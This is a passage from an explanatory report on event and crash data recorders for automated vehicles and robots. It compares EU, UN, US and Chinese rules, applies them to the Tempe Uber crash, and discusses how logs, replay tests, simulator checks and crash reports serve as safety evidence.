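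Draft guidance also covers access to the recorded data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a text that allows storage on or off the vehicle, provided that people can retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. If the vehicle has controls for manual driving, its display must also show when the system was switched on and off, with data protection limits on access to the exact times. A driver accused of causing a crash could then check part of the evidence without asking the manufacturer. Data stored off the vehicle would survive a fire, but the manufacturer may control the server, as Tesla did when its snapshot disappeared.

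### What counts as a detected object

Governments spent more than a year discussing how to record what the system had detected. GlobalAutoRegs lists German comments from March 2025 on recording "objects", European Commission proposals from the same month on object data and on systems run by a single neural network, and British lists of unresolved data elements from as late as November. In February 2026 the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom made a joint proposal on "detected objects" and the precision of the data (GlobalAutoRegs, *DSSAD*, 2026). The group approved definitions for detected objects that month.

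The definition matters because driving software rarely detects something with certainty. A detector might give a 30 percent probability that a shape at the kerb is a pedestrian, while the planner ignores anything below 50 percent. If the recorder keeps only the objects that the planner uses, the log will be the same as if the detector had found nothing. Engineers could fix the first problem by lowering the threshold, but the second only by improving the sensors or the network. A definition that includes weak detections, with their probabilities, would distinguish the two cases.

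The required images are most useful when a single network does all the driving and has no list of objects to record, because they show the scene regardless of how the software interpreted it.

Object data takes too little storage to justify leaving it out. A list of 100 objects at 64 bytes each, recorded ten times a second for 14 seconds, takes up about 900 kilobytes, a seventh of the size of one uncompressed 1920 × 1080 image. Trade secrecy is a more reasonable objection for manufacturers to raise.

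### When a near miss should trigger the recorder

The European Commission's proposal for a time-to-collision trigger set off an argument in late 2025, which is documented on GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission presented an analysis of a "Euclidean" time to collision in September, the carmakers' and suppliers' associations replied with a position paper in October, and SAE suggested thresholds in November. In December the Commission offered two versions, one Euclidean and one predicted.

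The two versions would save very different sets of events. A predicted time to collision depends on where the software expects each road user to go. The EU's 2022 regulation defines time to collision similarly, "taking into account their paths". A Euclidean time to collision uses only the straight-line distance to an object and how fast that distance is shrinking, not a predicted path.

Suppose a car at 14 metres a second passes a pedestrian who is standing on the pavement one metre to the side of its path. When the car is 14 metres away, the Euclidean time to collision is about one second, so a trigger set at 1.5 seconds has already fired, although she never moves. On a street with a person or a parked car every ten metres, the threshold would be crossed more than once a second. A trigger based on her predicted path does not fire, because the software predicts that she will stay where she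 is. But if she steps out and the prediction is wrong, as Uber's was in Tempe, that trigger fires late or never.

A recorder with a ring buffer can wait until the pedestrian has passed, measure how close the car came to her and how fast it was going, and save the last few seconds if the gap was under, say, half a metre. Because this requires no prediction, it would not repeat the software's mistake about where she was heading, but it would still miss anyone the sensors never detected.

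The second phase of the group's work, on near misses, was on the agenda for its October 2026 meeting in Berlin. Triggers for lorries and buses were also in dispute. Their EDRs can save data at the vehicle's last stop, when a safety system acts or after sudden deceleration, and OICA and CLEPA called all three unreliable signs of a crash. The associations preferred a trigger based on a detected collision, along with either an optional trigger when airbags or similar restraints fire or a new independent trigger. That is reasonable for collisions with other lorries, but a collision with a pedestrian may not fire any restraint, so the system would then have to detect the collision itself.

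### Crash recorders

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the rules for EDRs in cars and vans, and EU law makes fitting one compulsory. The US rule covers only EDRs that makers choose to fit, though nearly all do. The European list began with 41 data elements. A second group, which makers had longer to prepare for, has applied to newly registered vehicles since 7 July 2026, according to EUDARTS Group's *EDR in Europe*. Regulation No. 169 covers heavy vehicles.

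Both systems are moving towards more frequent readings. The longer US record will contain ten a second, and in March 2026 the UN group also chose ten a second, rather than two, for its next revision, due in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that industry objected to the burden and that regulators supported the change because it helps with accident reconstruction. At 44 mph, a car travels nearly ten metres between readings at two a second, and about two metres at ten a second.

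The same group put off deciding what an EDR in an automated vehicle should record, because it first wanted to know how much of that the DSSAD already covers. Whatever it decides, the two recorders will need to share a clock or a common event, or investigators will have to align their records by hand.

DSSAD rules for automated driving do not cover driver assistance, so they would not have applied to the Tesla using Autopilot in Key Largo or the Xiaomi using NOA in Tongling. China's compulsory standard, GB 44497, has the same limit. It covers what a DSSAD must record, along with data storage, read-out, security and crash resistance, and it distinguishes single time-stamped events from events that need data over a period of time. In January 2026 China's delegate told the UN working party on automated vehicles that a corresponding national regulation builds on the draft global regulation and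 adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The next EDR revision may require cars to record more about driver assistance. In May 2026 the UN group discussed adding data elements for assistance systems and for warnings to distracted or drowsy drivers. With such entries, police in Tongling could have seen whether NOA was steering and when it last warned the driver, without relying on the entries that Xiaomi chose to publish.

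### Robots and industrial machines

No regulation gives a care robot or a delivery robot a list like the EU's 17 occurrences. Two broader EU laws apply instead.

The 2023 Machinery Regulation covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. Their makers must enable the recording of data on how software that performs a safety function makes safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Machines must also keep a log of interventions and of each version of the safety software for five years after that version is uploaded.

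The regulation requires data on how software reached a safety decision, which accident investigators want, more directly than any vehicle rule does. But it doesn't specify fields, a sampling rate or a trigger, and the data serve only to show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the safety requirements. This provision gives an injured person no right to the data.

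The duty may also not cover the neural network that chooses a machine's path. Suppose a delivery robot chooses its path with a neural network, while a simple laser scanner stops it whenever something comes within half a metre. The scanner performs the safety function, so the maker can argue that the network's decisions need not be recorded. It is also unclear whether a network that stops learning before the robot is sold counts as self-evolving.

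The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify when the system may present a risk, monitor it after sale and oversee its operation. Suppliers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs an outside assessment before sale.

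Those purposes are sensible, but the Act lets each maker choose which events to log. Its only minimum list is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The Act has no such list for a robot arm that can break someone's wrist, so technical standards will have to supply one.

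The logging duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Road vehicles are mostly outside these duties because the EU only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules.

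### The rules applied to the Tempe crash

No DSSAD rule applied to Uber's prototype, but the seconds before its crash are known well enough to test what each rule would have preserved. The test checks which rows of the NTSB's timeline an investigator could have rebuilt from the required data, without Uber's engineering logs.

| Part of the timeline | EU event flags | EDR, if it triggers | UN images and time-series data |
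|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 2.5 seconds before impact: labels and predicted paths keep changing | Nothing | Speed | Speed; labels and paths only if the object data include them |
| 1.5 seconds before: plan to steer round her | Nothing | Speed | Speed and her image; the plan only if stored separately |
| 1.2 seconds before: braking suppressed | Possibly the start of an emergency operation | Speed | Speed and her image; the suppression only if stored separately |
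| 0.2 seconds before: alert and gentle slowdown | Possibly the start of an emergency operation | Speed and brake status | Speed and her image |
| 0.02 seconds before: operator takes the wheel | System switched off | Steering, if the EDR stores it | System switched off |
| 0.7 seconds after: operator brakes | Nothing | Nothing, because the driving data end at the impact | Falling speed |

If the impact had come at 21:58:30.1, the EU flags would have produced three entries: system switched on at 21:39:18, emergency operation started at 21:58:28 or 21:58:29, and system switched off at 21:58:30. The emergency's start time depends on whether the maker counts from when the software recognised the danger or from when it acted. The log would not show that the system had been tracking the woman for more than five seconds.

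The log might not show a collision, because the EU list applies "whenever the ADS is activated" and the operator's hand on the wheel had disengaged the system a fiftieth of a second before impact. If the operator had swerved and missed the woman, the log could contain the same three entries. Vehicles approved under this regulation avoid the problem because they may switch between automated and manual driving only while stationary. But a rule for cars that a driver can take over at speed needs a trigger that keeps working for some seconds after the system switches off.

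An ordinary EDR might have stored nothing. If the woman and her bicycle weighed 100 kg and the car 2,200 kg, the impact at 39 mph would have changed the car's speed by about 2.7 km/h, a third of the usual trigger threshold. If the EDR had triggered, a five-second record would have begun 0.6 seconds after the system first detected her, and a 20-second record would have covered the whole approach. Either would have shown the car slowing from about 45 to 39 mph, but not that most of this slowing was for a right turn.

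The UN rules do far better on timing, since their recording window opens 1.4 seconds before the first detection. The images would have helped less, because Uber's forward-facing cameras showed the woman only in the last two seconds. Similar images would not have shown her for most of the period when the labels were changing.

An investigator of the Tempe crash would therefore need the object data to learn more than the car's speed. Each object's position and label would show the software reclassifying the pedestrian from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle". A track number that stays with an object for as long as the software follows it would also show that the software kept starting to track her afresh. The predicted path would show that the software never expected her to cross. For 100 objects and paths of ten points each, track numbers and paths add about 1.2 megabytes to the 14-second record.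 All the object data would then take up about a third as much space as one uncompressed image.

The one second of suppressed braking would still be missing. The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a record of it, since a decision to hold back emergency braking is plainly part of a safety-related decision-making process. A warehouse truck with self-evolving software like Uber's would have to store data on that decision, but a car on a public road would not. One more flag, "braking requested but withheld", with the reason, would record it and take only a few bytes.

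## Logs and replay as evidence for certification

A logged reason for withheld braking would be useful even if nobody crashed. An engineer could offer a regulator a thousand such entries from ordinary driving, none followed by a collision, as evidence that the delay was harmless. The regulator could then ask how many involved a pedestrian. The UN rules of June 2026 leave much of the approval decision to arguments like this one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegate told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks.

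### How a safety case works

The main claim in a safety case depends on smaller ones, each with its own evidence. The claim that the delivery robot may use pavements at walking pace depends on three others: the robot detects people in time, it can stop in time, and it stops safely if a part fails. Logs of trial runs support the claim about detection, and braking tests on wet and dry paving support the claim about stopping in time. An assessor looks for gaps, such as trial runs that all took place in daylight when the robot will also work at night.

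Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft UN rules, calls the safety case their "center of gravity". The manufacturer must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, but the rules set no numerical limit for that risk. The EU's 2022 regulation comes a little closer to a numerical limit by defining a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

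The weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes it and picks the evidence. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is intended to limit this freedom. It lists topics that a safety case has to cover and requires an independent assessment. But it sets no pass mark, so two companies could both follow it while accepting different levels of risk. For the UN rules, a separate document is meant to explain what evidence will be enough. It was still in draft in the spring of 2026 and due to go before the working party that September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

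Logs can enter the case in three places:

- tests before approval, on a track, on the road or in replay
- proof that the manufacturer's simulator matches reality
- monitoring of the vehicles once they are in use

### Tests before approval

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer may use simulation, a test track and public roads, but simulation alone is not enough for approval. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, including a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, a fallen bicycle, and a stationary pedestrian who comes into view only when the vehicle ahead swerves. The list does not include a person pushing a bicycle across the road, as in Tempe, though the authority can add scenarios.

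The authority also chooses the speeds, positions and road curvature, and must record them so that others can repeat the test. The manufacturer has to demonstrate safety by other means for everything the authority does not test.

The same track runs also test the recorder. After a car brakes for a dummy, an assessor can find the emergency operation in the log and compare its time with the time measured by the track's instruments. The approval certificate has one entry for the data elements that the authority checked after the tests, and another for whether it verified the documents on retrieving the data and protecting it from manipulation.

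### "It passes every hard case we have"

A track can stage only a limited number of encounters, while a company with a large fleet may have thousands of difficult ones on file. Suppose it wants to update its driving software and replays 10,000 recorded hard cases on the new version. Its safety case might argue as follows:

1. The recorded cases are representative of the hard situations that the vehicles will meet.
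2. The replay shows what the new software would have done in each of them.
3. The software in the replay is the software that the vehicles will run.
4. The test for passing separates safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour.
5. The new software passes all 10,000 cases.
6. Therefore it is safe enough.

The logged cases may not be representative, because the old software and triggers determined which ones were recorded. They therefore include too few near misses with people the car never detected. They also come from situations the old version encountered, and a new version that turns left more aggressively will encounter others. The company can address this by adding a random sample of ordinary driving, weighting each type of situation by how often it occurs, and limiting its claim to the places and conditions in which it recorded the logs. This works well for updating a fleet that stays in the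 same area, but poorly for moving to a new city.

Faithful replay is hardest when the new software drives differently from the old, because a simulator then has to supply the rest of the case. These are also the cases where the test matters most, since the company learns little from a replay in which the software drives as before. The company can measure the simulator's errors against real runs and stage a sample of the changed cases on a track. It should also report how many replays diverged instead of quietly dropping them.

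The same software can behave differently on an office computer and in a car. EU rules give approved software an identification number, which helps prevent version mix-ups but doesn't address differences in hardware. To check the replay, the company can rerun a sample of cases on the vehicle's own computer and replay the old version on the logs from its own drives. If the old version repeats its logged commands in all but 30 of the 10,000 cases, the engineers have a rough idea of how far they can trust the replay.

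Judging the passes is simple in principle and laborious in practice.

 

An automatic judge needs the positions of the people in the scene, and the easiest source is the object list in the log. That list omits any pedestrian the old detector missed, so the new software could drive through her and still pass. Software that brakes hard for shadows can also pass. The EU tests account for this by checking that the car does not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. A company can have people mark the road users in the recorded images, set the limits for a safe passing distance before it runs the test, and count needless braking as a failure. This is feasible, but it requires people to look at thousands of clips.

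### What 10,000 passes prove

Suppose all four of those premises hold. Let p be the chance that the new software fails in a randomly chosen hard case. The chance that it passes 10,000 independent cases is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.0 / 10,000

Software that failed more than 3 times in 10,000 on average would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 10,000 cases without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

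The bound quickly stops holding when a premise weakens. The table shows the highest failure rate consistent with a clean result at 95 percent confidence.

| What is true of the 10,000 cases | Failures per 10,000 hard cases |
|---|---|
| Independent, representative and faithfully replayed | 3 |
| The replay reveals only 8 in 10 of the real failures | 3.7 |
| The replay reveals only half of them | 6 |
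| 2,000 replays diverged and were dropped, and those cases were no harder than the rest | 3.7 |
| 2,000 replays diverged, and nobody knows how they would have ended | Just over 2,000 |
| The clips come from 500 drives, and clips from one drive pass or fail together | 60 |
| The company tried 20 versions and learned only "pass" or "fail" each time | 6 |

Divergence probably does not happen at random, because a replay diverges when the new software acts differently from the log, and a new mistake is one way of acting differently. Random divergence would do little damage to the evidence.

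The last row accounts for the chance that a version passes by luck. A version with failure rate p passes everything with a probability of about e^(−10,000p), so the probability that at least one of 20 such versions passes is at most 20 times that. Setting this upper bound to 5 percent gives 10,000p = ln 400, or about 6.

Engineers usually study the cases that the software failed and repair it until it passes. The rule of three then no longer applies, because it assumes that the software was finished before anyone drew the cases. Software that had memorised the 10,000 answers would also pass them all. The Good–Turing estimate gives an idea of the risk: if 40 types of case occur exactly once among the 10,000, the chance that the next case is of an unseen type is about 40 in 10,000. At worst, the repaired software fails in every case of an unseen type. The remedy is to keep some cases sealed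 with the regulator or another outsider, and to replace them once the company has seen them. Logs that the fleet records after engineers freeze the software serve the same purpose.

Even the ideal bound is a rate of failures per hard case, while the public cares about crashes per mile. If a hard case comes up every 1,000 miles, 3 failures in 10,000 cases amount to 0.3 per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers on ordinary streets in four US urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, and about 0.022 involvements in fatal crashes. The company's record of no failures would therefore be good evidence that hard cases cause fewer crashes than people have overall. It would be almost no evidence about deaths, because the bound is more than 13 times the human rate for fatal crashes. To bring the bound down to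 that rate, the company would need about 136,000 cases without a failure. The calculation also leaves out failures outside hard cases, such as those on an empty road.

### Checking a simulator against logged runs

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. Part 4 of Annex III to the EU regulation gives a detailed version of such criteria. Stripped of its vocabulary, the core is a comparison between real runs and simulated copies of them:

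1. Choose what to compare, such as the share of objects detected, the car's position and speed over time, or the moment when it starts to brake.
2. Set the largest acceptable difference, and justify it for the purpose of the test.
3. Rebuild real runs in the simulator and run the same software.
4. Compare the results, separately for the sensor, road and vehicle models and for the whole.
5. Estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin to match.

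Suppose a log shows that a car travelling at 12 metres per second started braking 0.9 seconds after a pedestrian stepped out, then slowed at 6 metres per second squared. It travelled 10.8 metres before braking and 12 metres while braking, a total of 22.8 metres. In the simulator, where the images are cleaner and the brakes slightly too strong, the car reacts after 0.7 seconds, slows at 6.5 metres per second squared and stops in 19.5 metres. If the simulated car stops one metre short of a pedestrian, the real car would hit her. Engineers can correct the simulator or require at least 3.3 metres of extra room for a pass at that speed.

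Errors can also cancel out. A simulator that reacts after 0.7 seconds but slows at only 5 metres per second squared also stops the car in 22.8 metres, the same distance as the real car. At 6 metres a second, though, the real car needs 8.4 metres and the simulated one 7.8, so the simulator is again too optimistic. The regulation's separate checks of each model are therefore worthwhile, and the runs used for checking should differ from those used for tuning.

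The regulation requires manufacturers to store every version of the simulator that produced evidence and to make any random element repeatable. It sets no error limit. The manufacturer defines how much error is acceptable, and the authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests. The regulation also requires enough checking to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in unchecked scenarios, which no finite set of runs can guarantee.

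Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy of it and ran nine navigation programs both in the copy and on a real wheeled robot. The correlation between success in the simulator and success in the room was 0.18, where 1 is perfect, so the simulator was almost useless for predicting real performance. The programs had learned to slide along the simulator's walls, which real robots cannot do. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

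That second figure probably overstates the simulator's accuracy, because the researchers tuned the simulator to runs of the same nine programs. A high correlation also means only that programs which do better in the simulator tend to do better on the floor. A simulator could rank all nine correctly and still underestimate how often each one fails, and a safety case needs accurate failure rates.

### Aviation's approach to learned software

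Developers of aircraft software traditionally trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but nobody can do that for the weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, proposes "learning assurance" instead, in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). This approach shifts much of the scrutiny to the data. Applicants define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. This separation addresses the same problem as the sealed cases.

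Under the guidance, applicants should also record the operational data needed to explain afterwards what the system did and how it interacted with its user, and should provide a way to retrieve them. EASA treats recording for routine safety monitoring separately from recording for accident investigation, which makes sense because data that an airline downloads after every flight need not survive a crash. The record should also include the results of in-flight checks, such as whether the inputs are still within the approved conditions. If a camera system that finds runways had logged "outside approved conditions" during a bad approach, investigators would know where to start.

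Levels 1 and 2 cover software that assists a person or works alongside one. The guidance leaves out Level 3, the closest equivalent of a driverless car, in which the machine largely acts by itself. It also leaves out networks that keep learning in service.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The notice turns much of the guidance into general specifications for trustworthy AI, in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these specifications to particular parts of aviation.

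### Monitoring after approval

The yearly report that EU manufacturers must send the authority has to show that their vehicles perform on the road as the safety assessment predicted, so it tests the safety case itself. UL 4600 similarly calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show the company when a claim in its safety case is no longer true. If the delivery robot's safety case assumes that it loses sight of a pedestrian no more than once in 1,000 encounters, and the logs show that this happens five times in 1,000, the company can find out that its safety case is wrong before anyone is hurt.

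Part 5 of the EU annex sets the deadlines:

| What the manufacturer reports | When |
|---|---|
| Collisions with the system engaged that injure someone badly enough to need medical help, cause damage above a threshold or fire an airbag | Without delay |
| Driving outside the approved conditions; failing to reach a safe stop when necessary; a newly found scenario that forced a safety change | Within one month |
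| All of these, plus cyberattacks, user errors, tampering, maintenance problems and calls to remote operators, per hour or per kilometre | Every year |

Authorities can ask for the data behind a report, and the manufacturer should tell them if it has processed the data first. The reporting rule covers collisions "known to the manufacturer", so a collision may go unreported if a car brushes a pedestrian without detecting the contact. Emergency manoeuvres that prevent a collision count as occurrences under the regulation's definition, but the list of what to report does not include them.

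Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies with automated vehicles in the United States to report crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This would include a crash like the one in Tempe.

### What US crash reports reveal about Waymo, and about themselves

The three researchers who counted the human crashes work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. They wanted to compare human drivers with Waymo's driverless cars, and they spent most of their effort making the federal data usable.

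The analysis started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same event, because Cruise and its owner General Motors both had to report each Cruise crash, and a contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers sent in its own reports. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. About a quarter of these did not belong in the comparison because they happened off public roads, a person was driving, or they were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Two more had no usable description, which left 736 incidents.

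People do not call the police about every scrape, so three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two had to agree. They judged that 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22 percent, were definitely or possibly worth reporting. These judgements are subjective, but the police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes marked as reportable and only 16 percent of the others.

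Only Waymo published its mileage, so only its crash rate could be calculated. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68 percent below the human rate. The rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco, and there was no difference in Austin, where the sample was small. A safety case that used the Phoenix result to support driving in San Francisco would have overstated the cars' advantage over human drivers there.

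The data on people outside the car are much weaker. Waymo's cars had one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist crash rate was 1.19 times the human rate, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.38 to 3.69 times. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues also caution that beating the average driver does not make a car safe, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which by itself lowers the number of injuries.

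The researchers complain that companies black out parts of nearly all the descriptions, and sometimes the whole text, and that "minor damage" can mean many things. They also object that the data do not show whether the automation was driving immediately before impact, or whether a remote worker was steering the car or only advising it. The injury scale differs from the one in police records, and companies do not have to report their mileage. The amended order of June 2025 raised the damage threshold, which should remove many trivial reports, but the researchers call their own method of reading every description unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

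Much of what the researchers had to infer is already in the vehicles' logs, including who was driving and how sharply the speed changed on impact. NHTSA could ask companies to report these details from the recorder. In a comment to the agency, IIHS asked for standard mileage reports and closer alignment with other crash databases. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) seeks to renew the reporting scheme with changes.

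Detecting a rise in the crash rate takes many miles of driving. Suppose a software update doubled Waymo's crash rate. Over a million miles, the expected number of reportable crashes would rise from 1.3 to 2.6, which would be indistinguishable from chance. Over ten million miles it would rise from 13 to 26, which would be hard to miss. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 39 million miles in 2024, so at that pace the increase would have taken about three months to detect. A smaller company might wait years, and would do better to monitor hard braking and close passes, which happen far more often than crashes.
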